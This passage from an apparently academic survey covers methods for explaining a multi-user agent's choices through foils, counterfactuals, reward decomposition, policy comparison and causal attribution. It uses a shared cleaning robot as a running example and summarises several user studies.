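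Winikoff measured how much naming a foil shortens an explanation by generating 1,000 random trees and comparing the full explanation of each action with the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. The median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing once full explanations had more than about ten parts.

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, in three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3 to 3.2 with full ones. However, neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly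 compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

When participants also saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. Winikoff suspects that in one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one used a badly chosen alternative. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That explains why it did not toss the pancake instead. Anyone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was done, which only the full explanation mentioned.

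In the other scenario, which looks similar, a drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it was flying there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. Most people would surely have wondered why it was not guiding the rescuer. The reason was a low battery, which appeared only in the full explanation. The drone had openly named charging as its foil, but this did not help because it was the wrong foil. Winikoff recommends letting the user state the foil.

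### Building the alternative from a wish

Even a person who names an alternative seldom describes all of it. A teacher who asks why she doesn't have Fridays off has mentioned one feature of a timetable, and thousands of timetables may share it. The program has to fill in the rest before it can compare her alternative with the timetable it chose.

One way to find the alternative is to turn the person's wish into a constraint and plan again. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a robot that looks after an elderly man. To get him to exercise, the robot lies that it will be scrapped if it cannot keep him healthy. A moderator wants to compare this with begging him to exercise. The program adds constraints that forbid the lie and require the begging, runs the same planner again, and checks both plans against an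 ethical principle the moderator has chosen. Under a rule against intrinsically bad actions, the original plan fails and the alternative passes, so the moderator was right to object. The moderator can then suggest a change to the new plan, and the program repeats the process.

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, adapt the idea to decisions that affect many people at once. Their method, CMAoE, answers questions of the form "Why does this solution not have property P?" It works in four steps:

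1. Add the wish to the original problem as a constraint that any new solution must satisfy.
2. Add a penalty for every change from the original solution.
3. Solve the problem again.
4. List the differences between the two solutions, grouped by person.

Without the penalty, the program might rearrange things unrelated to the question. If the cleaning robot planned a whole month and Ana asked about one night, a new plan could also move the cleaning on twenty other nights. She would then get a long list of mostly irrelevant changes.

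When larger totals are better, the program solves the new problem by maximizing

α · f(x′) − β · Σ z

Here x′ is the new solution and f(x′) is its total value under the original combining rule. For each yes-or-no decision, z is 1 if the new solution differs from the original and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β balance total value against the number of changes. If α is much larger than β, the program searches for the best solution that grants the wish and uses the number of changes only to break ties. If β is much larger, it searches for the solution with the fewest changes.

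In their example, several people share a storage room that is too small for everything they own. Alice asks why her bed is not in it. To answer her, the program solves the problem again with the requirement that her bed be in the room. Suppose the only change is that Alice's bed, which is worth 2 points to her, replaces Bob's, which is worth 4 to him. A short answer would be that the total falls by 2 points, while the full answer is that Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 4.

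In a larger case from the user study, seven people share a full room with 55 units of space. One of them, Tal, asks about a bed that takes up 25 units and is worth 4 points to Tal. To fit it in, the program removes Tal's computer and fan, as well as a lamp, a chair, some clothes, a fridge and a table that belong to four other people. The things removed are worth 17 points, so the total falls by 13. If β is much larger than α, the program could free the same space by removing six things instead of seven, taking a second chair in place of two small items, but the total would fall further.

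Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on four kinds of problem: filling a storage room, sharing out tasks, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles. On small problems, the settings gave equally good solutions with the same number of changes in 67 of 100 storage cases, but in only 9 of 100 routing cases. Producing an explanation took less time than solving the original problem for seating and routing. It took longer for storage and task sharing, though seldom more than ten times as long.

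The cleaning robot makes only one decision, so a wish for 7 am fully specifies the alternative. But Ana could ask, without naming a time, why the robot did not pick one that gave her at least a 20% chance of sleeping on. Both 9 pm and 7 am qualify. The robot would compare 2 am with 7 am, because 7 am has a higher sum than 9 pm, and so would answer the strongest version of her complaint.

### Whether the comparison satisfies people

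In their first user study, Zehtabi and colleagues asked 207 computer science students to imagine being one of the people affected. Each student judged two or three outcomes, rating their satisfaction and their desire to complain from 1 to 5. They then received one of three answers and rated both again. One was an apology that gave no reason, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." The short answer was a statement that the total value would decrease if the program granted the student's wish. The full answer listed what each person would gain or lose.

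Each cell below gives mean satisfaction followed by the mean wish to complain.

| Task | Before any answer | After the apology | After the short answer | After the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Sharing tasks | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
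| Vehicle routing | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

The apology had little effect, so people were responding to the content of the other answers and not merely to getting a reply. For sharing tasks, though, the overall effect of answer type fell just short of statistical significance.

Even with the full answer, average satisfaction was below the middle of the scale. The researchers had made every outcome very unfavourable to the participant, to give people something to complain about. The study therefore provides little evidence about milder disappointments, which are probably more common in a household. Unlike Ana, the students also did not have to live with the result.

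The short answer also did worryingly well. When the program shared out tasks, students were about as satisfied after reading that the total would decrease as after reading who would lose what. A company that wanted fewer complaints could give only the short answer, even though students could not check it and it did not tell them whose interests stood in their way.

### Telling people what would have changed the result

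Other researchers answer the same questions with counterfactual explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (the European Union's data protection law), Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck consider a patient who asks why an appointment is three months away. The answer might be that the patient's urgency level was 3, and that a patient at level 5 would have been given an appointment next month.

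Their method changes only facts about the person asking. A change to somebody else's urgency would be of little use to the patient, and might reveal private information. When a program makes yes-or-no choices to maximize a sum, the calculation is short:

new value = old value + loss in the total from granting the wish

Cleaning at 7 am would lower the household's total from 19 to 17, so Ana would have had to value 7 am at 7 + 2 = 9 for the totals to be equal. By the same arithmetic, Tal's bed would have had to be worth 4 + 13 = 17 points. The storage problems in Zehtabi and colleagues' experiments used values from 1 to 5, so no value in that range would have put the bed in the room.

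*Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* (Korikov and Beck, 2021) extends the method to wishes about several things at once. Suppose a manufacturer asks why part A does not arrive in two days and part B in five. The program finds the best schedule with those dates, then looks for the smallest change in the priorities of A and B that would make that schedule the best overall. The manufacturer might learn that raising A's priority from level 1 to level 3 would cost $50, and raising B's from level 1 to level 4 would cost $30.

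Such an answer is useful to somebody who can pay, but it does not always exist. Korikov and Beck tested questions about a machine that must process ten jobs one after another. When a question fixed the start times of eight jobs, in 16 of 20 cases no change to those jobs' priorities would have produced the requested schedule, even though every requested schedule was possible.

In a second study, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their contrastive answers with counterfactual ones from Korikov and Beck's method. They recruited 40 computer science students and graduates and used two of the earlier tasks. In the storage task, mean satisfaction rose from 1.37 to 2.68 after a contrastive answer and to 2.19 after a counterfactual one. The wish to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 after a contrastive answer and to 3.81 after a counterfactual one. Participants also rated the contrastive answers higher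 on each of seven statements, including that they were satisfying, detailed and complete.

In the wedding-seating task, by contrast, mean satisfaction did not rise. It went from 3.23 to 3.09 after contrastive answers and to 3.00 after counterfactual ones. The wish to complain fell from 3.27 to about 2.6 with both. People were already fairly content with the seating before they read an explanation, so there may have been little disappointment to relieve.

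Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that contrastive answers raise satisfaction more than counterfactual ones, but in their own statistical tests the difference was not significant in either task. The evidence is better for complaints and quality ratings, but only in the storage task. A study with two tasks and 40 people is too small to show which kind of answer is better in general.

The choice probably depends on what the person can do with the answer. A patient whose condition has worsened can ask a doctor to reassess the urgency level. But if the robot tells Ana that 7 am needed 9 points to tie, she can use that only to misreport her values. A comparison with 7 am at least shows her what the others would have lost.

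### Answering with a simulated negotiation

Zehtabi and colleagues show what other people would lose if a person's wish were granted, while *'Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) shows what would happen if the person tried to get those people to agree to it. Its program, AITA, divides tasks among a team. Using information about how burdensome each task is for each person, it simulates a negotiation in which participants take turns proposing how to divide the work. AITA also takes part, representing the team's overall performance. If anyone rejects a proposal, the next participant makes another. By reasoning backwards from the end of the negotiation, AITA finds a division that everyone would accept because holding out would not get them anything better. It proposes that division at the start, so nobody has to bargain.

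A person who disagrees can suggest a different division, and AITA replays the negotiation from there. In one example, two people share five tasks. AITA gives tasks 1, 3 and 4 to one of them and tasks 2 and 5 to the other, who thinks task 5 is as much work as the other four together and wants to do only that. In the replay, this proposal fails, and so does AITA's next suggestion, that this person do tasks 4 and 5. The teammate then proposes that the person do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everybody accepts, so the person who objected would end up with one more task than in the original division.

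This answer concedes that the person would have been better off with the alternative. It explains why they could not have got it, but not why the team is better off without it. Someone with a weak bargaining position might accept the prediction and still think the result unfair. The answer is also faithful only if the agent chose by simulating a negotiation, as AITA does. The cleaning robot added up values, so describing how the housemates would have negotiated would not explain its choice.

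Zahedi and colleagues also consider why people object. They assume that people know how hard tasks are for themselves but can misjudge how hard they are for others. Somebody who underestimates how hard a task is for a teammate will think it reasonable to give that teammate the task. In simulations, the worse these underestimates were, the longer the negotiation AITA had to show. People who overestimated the burden on others tended not to object, since they expected others to reject any change. If Ana does not know about Ben's guests, she will think cleaning at 7 am causes almost no trouble, so the robot should start by telling her about the guests.

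The researchers tested AITA with 38 students on two scenarios, cooking a restaurant meal and doing a class project, and with 40 more on writing a research paper. Participants could accept AITA's division as fair or pick an alternative from a short list. They accepted it in 84.2% of cases for cooking, 86.4% for the class project and 55% for the paper. Those who objected mostly picked the alternative that AITA had predicted. For the paper, 37.5% of all participants picked the predicted alternative and 7.5% picked another. For the class project, the difference between these two groups was too small to be reliable. Because people chose from a prepared list, the results do not show that AITA can predict an alternative they came up with themselves.

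In the cooking and class project scenarios, the participants who objected rated the negotiation as more convincing than either a bare statement that others would reject their idea or a complete table of everyone's costs. They did not find it any easier to understand. Only about one participant in seven objected, so the ratings come from very few people.

### When there is nothing to compare

All these methods need an alternative the agent can construct. Zehtabi and colleagues assume that the agent can always grant the wish, though doing so might lower the total. Suppose Ana asks why the robot did not pick a time that gave her a 70% chance of staying asleep and Ben a 90% chance of a clean floor. No such time exists, so a program that added both demands as constraints would find no solution.

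Ana's wish is impossible as stated, but the robot can tell her what changes would make it possible. Dev Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding counterfactual explanations through constraint relaxations*, propose this approach for programs whose users make conflicting demands. Such programs usually tell users which demands to give up. The robot could tell Ana that 7 am would meet her wish if she accepted a 50% chance of a clean floor, and that 9 pm would meet it if she accepted a 20% chance of sleeping on. Both replies give her an achievable alternative to ask about.

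Some alternatives are possible in the flat but missing from the robot's model. Ana might have meant "rather than asking us first" or "rather than sweeping quietly with a broom". The robot chose among three cleaning times and never considered either, so it has no values to compare. Substituting the nearest option it did consider would repeat the mistake with the pancake. The true explanation is that nobody gave the robot that option, which the housemates can change.

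A question can also compare people instead of actions, as in "Why did you do what Ben wanted and not what I wanted?" *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such questions from those about why one case turned out one way rather than another. To explain why two similar people got different results, its method looks for the shortest description that separates what is peculiar to each person from what they have in common. For instance, if two loan applicants had the same income but different debts, the debts would explain their different credit ratings, and the income would be part of the shared background.

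If the two cases do not differ in the way the question assumes, the method returns an error. An agent should then tell the person in plain words that the assumption is wrong. Ana's question assumes that Ben's wish prevailed over hers. If Ben's wish alone would not have been enough, the robot should correct her before it explains anything. Winikoff makes the same point about single actions. If someone asks an agent why it did something that it did not do, the agent should say that it did not do it.

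When several alternatives would grant a wish equally well, Zehtabi and colleagues' program shows only one of them. Suppose Alice's bed could replace either Bob's bed or a third person's, with the same loss to the total. If the program happens to pick Bob's, Alice will think that Bob is the obstacle, although it could just as well have picked the other person's. Zehtabi and colleagues suggest offering a varied set of alternatives in future. In a shared flat, the robot should at least mention that other alternatives exist, so that one housemate is not blamed by accident.

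The alternative may also be just as good as what the agent did. If 2 am had been worth 7 points to Cal instead of 9, it would have tied with 7 am at 17, and the robot would have had to choose between them arbitrarily. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck exclude such cases because they see no meaningful explanation to give. But Ana would be glad to hear that 2 am scored no higher than 7 am. She could then ask the robot to clean at 7 am from now on, and it would have no reason to refuse under its own rule.

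## Comparing what each person gains and loses

Once it is clear that Ana means 7 am, the robot can subtract each person's value for 7 am from their value for 2 am. The differences are −6 for Ana, +4 for Ben and +4 for Cal. They add up to +2, the margin by which 2 am won, 19 to 17.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed this comparison for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error from rewards. *Reward decomposition* splits the reward into meaningful parts and keeps a separate value for each part. In a racing game, for example, an agent may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and its total score does not show which. The parts in their work are kinds of reward, but the arithmetic is the same when each part belongs to a person. For fact a and foil b, the difference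 for person i is

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

If people have different weights, the robot multiplies each difference by that person's weight. If the household had agreed to give Ana double weight, the weighted differences would have been −12, +4 and +4, and the robot would have cleaned at 7 am. The robot should tell people the weights as well as the differences. Otherwise Ana could not tell whether her loss was small or was large but had a low weight.

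### The fewest people the robot must name

With three housemates, the robot can list every difference. With thirty, the list would be too long to follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains just enough of the differences to prove that the fact beat the foil. For an agent that adds up people's values, the steps are:

1. Add up the losses of everyone who would have been better off with the foil.
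2. Find the smallest group of people whose gains together exceed that total. Starting with the largest gain and working downwards finds it quickly.
3. Add up that group's gains, leaving out the smallest one.
4. Find the smallest group of people whose losses together exceed the result of step 3. Their losses show why the robot could not leave out any of the gains it named.

Ana is the only person who lost, so the total in step 1 is 6. Ben's gain of 4 is not enough to outweigh it, and neither is Cal's, but together they come to 8. Leaving one of them out gives 4, which Ana's loss exceeds. The robot must therefore name all three people:

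"I cleaned at 2 am rather than 7 am because Ben and Cal each gained 4 points, which together outweighed the 6 points you lost. I counted the three of you equally."

The method doesn't shorten the explanation here, and Juozapaitis and colleagues acknowledge that it never does when every reason is needed. It can shorten explanations a lot when there are more reasons. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues tested an earlier version on a simulated agent that collects fruit and tries to avoid lightning. Its reward had nine parts, eight for the places where fruit grows and one for lightning. In one comparison, four parts counted against the agent's move by a total of 0.20, and three pieces of fruit worth a total of 0.22 were enough to outweigh them. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single part was enough. However, this was one small artificial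 problem, and people's interests may be more evenly opposed than the parts of this agent's reward.

When the parts are people, a short explanation can also single one of them out unfairly. Suppose Ana had valued 7 am at 4 points, so that she lost only 3. Either Ben's gain or Cal's would then outweigh her loss on its own. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties with a fixed ordering of the reasons. If the robot used alphabetical order, it would name only Ben, and Ana would blame him even though the robot would have cleaned at 2 am without him. Scores that measure how much each person's wishes contributed to the choice can avoid this.

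A minimal explanation can also leave out the person asking. Suppose a fourth housemate, Dee, lost 1 point while the other differences stayed the same. The losses would total 7, and Ben's and Cal's gains would still outweigh them. Ana's loss alone would show why both gains were necessary, so if Dee asked why the robot chose 2 am, the minimal explanation would not mention Dee. The robot should always include the effect on the person asking, even when the proof is complete without it.

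### When the choice does not rest on a sum

Gains can outweigh losses only if the agent adds them up. Suppose the robot cleaned at 7 am to protect the worst-off person, and Cal asked why it had not cleaned at 2 am. Compared with 2 am, cleaning at 7 am is 6 points better for Ana and 4 points worse for both Ben and Cal. Ana's gain of 6 is smaller than the combined loss of 8, so no minimal sufficient explanation exists.

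The failure is worse when the method's answer looks right. If Ben asked the same robot why it had not cleaned at 9 pm, the differences would be +5 for Ana, −4 for Ben and +1 for Cal. The robot could truthfully tell him that Ana's gain outweighs his loss, but it never compared those two numbers. It chose 7 am because the lowest value for anyone is 5 then and only 2 at 9 pm. To explain its choice faithfully, the robot would say who is worst off under each option and how badly off they are: "At 9 pm Ana would have had only 2 points. At 7 am nobody has fewer than 5."

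If the robot instead ranks people by strict priority, it only has to name the highest-ranked person for whom the two options differ. If it multiplies people's values, it should compare ratios. Moving from 2 am to 7 am makes Ana's value seven times as large and reduces Ben's and Cal's to five ninths each. Since 7 × 5/9 × 5/9 is about 2.2, the product more than doubles. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the method for finding a minimal explanation also works here.

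Many extensions of reward decomposition still assume that the parts of the reward add up to the total. For instance, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each part by when the agent expects to receive it, but requires the parts to combine linearly. A robot that plans a whole week could use this split to tell Ana that she loses sleep tonight and gets it back on Thursday. *FairDICE* (2025) describes growing interest in non-linear rules because weighted sums fail to capture fairness. These explanations may therefore be least suited to the agents designed with the most attention to fairness.

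### Values that assume the wrong future

If the robot cleaned every night, the value of tonight's choice to Ana would also depend on what the robot did tomorrow, which the robot would have to predict correctly.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that a popular earlier method gets this wrong because it learns the value of each part as if the agent would pursue only that part from then on. For the housemates, the method would learn Ana's value as if the robot cleaned at 7 am for the rest of the week, and Cal's as if it cleaned at 2 am. The robot might be able to achieve either value, but it cannot achieve both.

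The problem appeared in a small grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An agent trained with the earlier method reached the square directly below the treasure, which was worth 15 points, then moved right into a wall and stayed there until time ran out. The separate values showed why it didn't move up to take the treasure, which would have ended the game. For moving right, its value for gold included gold it could still fetch, and its value for treasure included collecting the treasure later.

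Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total value, then updates each part's value assuming the agent will take that action. They prove that each part's value becomes correct for the best overall policy if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough. In the grid, the learned values ended up almost identical to the exact ones, while the earlier method's values stayed far off.

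An explanation based on the earlier method could still be faithful, because the agent did use those numbers to choose. But it would give people false expectations of what they will get. A housemate who accepts a loss tonight because of a promised gain tomorrow needs the prediction to be correct, as well as the explanation to be faithful.

Separate values can also reveal influences on a choice that don't come from any person's interests. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and found that its decisions depended on extra rewards that designers had added to guide the learning, for things like low speed and being near the landing pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. If a manufacturer gave the cleaning robot a similar bonus for saving its battery, the differences for Ana, Ben and Cal would not add up to the margin by which 2 am won, so the robot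 would have to list the bonus as a separate reason.

Comparing gains and losses this way requires a reward that is split into parts. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) notes as a drawback that developers must design the agent and its reward function specifically for reward decomposition. *TalkToAgent* (2025) avoids some of this work by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each part separately. That could separate three people's rewards if the code calculates each one before adding them.

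### Comparing whole policies

Ana might object to the robot's whole routine, not just to what it did one night. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) explain entire policies in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. The robot in their example delivers packages in a building and tries to minimize travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas, which they call *quality attributes*. It chooses the policy with the lowest weighted sum of the three expected totals.

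The robot reports travel time in minutes and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so a total would mean nothing to the user. The robot therefore reports how often each degree of intrusiveness occurs, for example that it will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. Points that measure how much a person values an outcome are just as artificial. Ana would learn more from hearing that her chance of staying asleep fell from 70% to 10% than from hearing that she lost 6 points.

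To find alternatives to compare with its policy, the program takes each attribute in turn:

1. It sets a target that improves on the chosen policy by some minimum amount.
2. It gives that attribute a very small weight and leaves the other weights as they were.
3. It finds the policy with the lowest weighted sum that meets the target.

The result is a Pareto-optimal policy that improves one attribute while worsening the others as little as possible. This resembles solving the problem again with a user's request as a constraint, except that the program chooses the constraint. The program considers only deterministic policies, partly because they are easier to describe. If no policy improves an attribute, the robot says the attribute is already as good as it can be.

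The robot then fills in a fixed template. It says what it could have improved, by how much, and with which alternative. It then says what that alternative would have made worse, and that the improvement was not worth it. For example, it might reject a route that is 5 minutes faster because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher.

If the minimum improvement is too small, the alternative may be almost the same as the chosen policy, and the user may learn nothing from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest asking for a large improvement but letting the program fall short of it at a penalty. They leave open how to choose the target and the penalty, but mention that the user could set the target.

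The study tested the explanations on 99 people, after excluding seven others who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices to use as their priorities, such as $1 for every second of travel time, and judged three of the robot's routes. In half of the study's 48 questions, the robot's route was the best one at the participant's prices, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities. Everybody saw the route with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half the participants also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

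The odds of a correct judgement were about 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although Sukkerd and colleagues describe it that way in their discussion. Their fitted model implies the following chances for a typical participant and question:

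| The robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

When the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.36 times as high. Participants were no less confident in those cases, so they made more mistakes without noticing. Without explanations, they did slightly worse than chance. This matters for shared robots because an agent that balances three people's wishes will seldom have exactly the same priorities as any one of them.

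The explanations may have helped mainly by suggesting other routes. Participants had to judge whether a better route existed. Those with explanations could work out the cost of the suggested routes from their price list, while the others had to find alternatives on the map themselves. The study is good evidence that alternatives help people notice when a robot has different priorities, but weaker evidence that people understood how the robot reasoned.

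### When each attribute is a person

The attributes in that study all belong to one user, who cares about speed, safety and privacy to different degrees. If each attribute instead measures the value to a different person, the same program can look for a policy that is better for Ana, then for Ben, then for Cal. At 2 am Ben and Cal already have the highest values they can get, so only Ana has a better alternative to hear about.

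The alternative Ana hears about depends on the minimum gain the program requires for her. If the minimum is 1 point, the program finds 9 pm, and Ben and Cal lose 5 points in total. If it is 2 or more, the program finds 7 am, and they lose 8. A program that looks for the improvement with the smallest total loss for the others could therefore tell Ana about 9 pm when she wanted to know about 7 am.

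With 7 am as the alternative, the template gives roughly this answer:

"Cleaning at 7 am would have raised your chance of staying asleep from 10% to 70%. But it would have cut the chance of a clean floor for Ben's guests from 90% to 50%, and Cal would have paid more for power. I decided against it because I count the three of you equally, and their losses together would have been larger than your gain."

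The last sentence now means something different. When a delivery robot tells its only user that a faster route is not worth the extra collisions, it is making a claim about that user's priorities. If the user says the claim is wrong, the robot should change its weights. But when the cleaning robot tells Ana that her sleep is not worth what the others would lose, it is weighing her interests against other people's. Even if the robot is right about what all three people want, Ana can dispute the decision to count everyone equally, or the scales it used to measure their values.

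Explanations also have to be judged differently when a robot serves several people. Participants in the study could check the robot's route against one price list, so every question had a correct answer. Ana can't judge from her own priorities whether the robot balanced three people's priorities properly. She would need to know the rule the household agreed on and check whether the robot followed it.

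### Showing what would have happened

Numbers may mean little to people who have not seen the behavior they lead to. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether bar charts of decomposed values help people work out an agent's priorities. They showed scenes from a driving simulation to 127 people and scenes from the game Pacman to 159 others. In both cases, people who saw the charts identified the agent's priorities significantly more often than people who only watched the agent act. The charts hardly changed people's confidence or satisfaction.

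The Pacman agents also show how such a chart could mislead a household. One agent gave every kind of reward the same weight but concentrated on ordinary pills, which earned the fewest points each, because the maze was full of them. A bar can therefore be long because a lot is at stake or because the agent gives it a lot of weight. If Ben's bar is long every night, Ana may conclude that the robot favours him when he just has more to gain.

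Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, combined the bars with short films of the agent's behaviour. In each film, the agent takes either its chosen action or its second-best action, then follows its usual policy. Viewers see the two results side by side, so they can learn why the agent made its choice from the bars and what difference it made from the films.

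*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, reports two studies. Participants watched simulated cars and judged which of two goals, such as speed or changing lanes, each car's agent prioritised. The first study had 115 participants, some of whom saw only a summary of the car's behaviour. In the second, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation.

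| Explanation | Correct in the first study | Correct in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| Films of both actions | 42% | 40% |
| Bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and films together | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies. Yet in the second study, 57% of participants ranked the films first and 53% ranked the combination last. One of them found it too confusing. A household that chose its robot's explanations based on which kind people liked would probably pick a less informative kind.

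In Ana's case, the robot's second-best option is 7 am, so the films would happen to show the alternative she has in mind. Amitai and colleagues say that users could also choose the alternative. Chance is harder to show because a single film shows only one outcome. Cleaning at 7 am leaves the floor clean by eight only half the time, but the film would show either a clean floor or guests stepping over a bucket. The robot should show several runs or state the probability alongside the film.

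Even an accurate comparison doesn't show whether a loss comes from the agent's priorities or from its limited skill. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate the two by comparing a cautious self-driving policy with a fast one. It attributes a disagreement to preferences only if both policies strongly favour their own action, rate the starting situation about equally and, a few steps later, rate their own results about equally. If one policy's rating of its own result is much lower, that policy is probably just the less capable driver. In the flat, Ana's loss could be large because the robot is needlessly loud, in which case a quieter motor would help her more than a larger weight in the robot's decisions.

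### Policies between the agent's and the person's

The comparisons so far set one option against another, but a person who dislikes a routine may accept a partial change. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026) produce a range of policies between what the agent does now and what the person wants.

The person states wishes, such as "eventually reach the treasure" or "always stay on safe squares", in a formal language for describing sequences of events. The program scores each policy on how closely it follows the original policy, adding 1 point for every step that matches and subtracting 5 for every step that does not. It also gives a separate score for each wish. It then searches for Pareto-optimal policies across all the scores without fixing any weights, because Lequen and colleagues think a single compromise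 would reveal little about why the agent acts as it does.

In one test, an agent took the shortest route along a cliff and ignored a treasure. Given one wish for the treasure and another for safety, the program found four policies: the original, one for each wish, and one that granted both but differed most from the original. When the researchers moved the treasure to an unsafe square, the program found only three policies because no route could grant both wishes. If the two wishes came from different people, this result would show them that they cannot both have everything they asked for.

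Another test involved a waiter who served two tables and cleared them in 27 steps. When the program was asked never to leave both tables dirty at once, it found a policy that also finished two steps sooner, because the original policy had wasted time waiting. Somebody who questions an agent's choice may have found an improvement, in which case the agent should adopt it instead of defending its original choice.

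If the cleaning robot planned a week at a time, the policies between cleaning at 2 am every day and cleaning at 7 am every day would include cleaning at 7 am on one day, on two days, and so on. Each day switched to 7 am would give Ana 6 more points and Ben and Cal 4 fewer each. The method of Lequen and colleagues could not produce those figures, because it needs only the agent's policy and has no access to its rewards or values. It can therefore be used with agents whose reward function is unknown, but it shows what a compromise would look like without showing who would lose by it. A robot that kept separate values for each person could list everyone's gains and losses for every schedule, and the housemates could choose among the schedules.

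The tests used small grids of at most 576 states, in which every action had only one possible result. In the flat, no policy can guarantee that Ana stays asleep, so her wish would have to be about the cleaning time or probabilities. Lequen and colleagues also did not test whether people understand an agent better after seeing the range of policies.

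## Tracing a choice to what each person asked for

Ana now knows that she lost 6 points and that Ben and Cal gained 4 each. She may still wonder whether the robot would have let her sleep if Ben had not asked for a clean floor. The robot can find out by repeating its calculation without Ben's values. It can then do the same for the others.

| Whose values count | 9 pm | 2 am | 7 am | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
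| Everyone's | 15 | 19 | 17 | 2 am |
| Everyone's except Ana's | 13 | 18 | 10 | 2 am |
| Everyone's except Ben's | 6 | 10 | 12 | 7 am |
| Everyone's except Cal's | 11 | 10 | 12 | 7 am |

Leaving out either Ben or Cal changes the choice to 7 am, but leaving out Ana doesn't change it. The last row shows that Ana would have slept without Cal, so she would be wrong to think that Ben alone prevailed over her.

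This test also works for rules that do not add up values. A robot that protected the worst-off person would clean at 7 am. It would switch to 2 am if Ana's values were left out, but would still clean at 7 am without Ben's or Cal's. It could tell Cal that the choice depended only on Ana's wishes.

### When no single person makes the difference

Suppose a fourth housemate, Dee, has the same values as Cal. The sums become 19 for 9 pm, 28 for 2 am and 22 for 7 am. The robot still chooses 2 am, and it would do so if any one of the four were left out. The test would then wrongly suggest that nobody's wishes caused the choice.

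Halpern and Pearl discuss the same problem in *Causes and Explanations*, using a forest fire as an example. Two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, yet both matches seem to be causes.

Their solution uses a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. Some variables describe background conditions that are taken as given, such as whether the wood is dry. The rest can be causes or effects. To work out what would have happened if the first arsonist had not dropped a match, one sets the variable for that arsonist to "no match", leaves the other equations alone and solves them.

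In the flat, the variables are each person's values, the three sums and the choice. The robot's equations are in its program, whereas outside observers have to guess the equations behind a forest fire.

Nashed and colleagues use a definition from Halpern and Pearl. An input is a *weak cause* of a choice if it meets these conditions:

1. The input had its actual value, and the agent made the choice.
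2. There is some set of other inputs, possibly empty, that one can change so that two things hold. Changing the input as well alters the choice. But if the input keeps its actual value, the choice stays the same, even when one makes only some of the other changes.

A weak cause can also be a group of inputs. An *actual cause* is a weak cause with no smaller part that is also a weak cause. With the original three housemates, Ben's and Cal's values together are a weak cause of the choice, but not an actual cause, because Ben's values alone are a weak cause.

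With Dee in the flat, the robot still chooses 2 am if it leaves out Cal's values, but it chooses 7 am if it also leaves out Ben's. Ben's values are therefore a cause of the choice, and by the same reasoning so are Cal's and Dee's. Ana's are not, because leaving them out can only make 2 am compare better with the other times.

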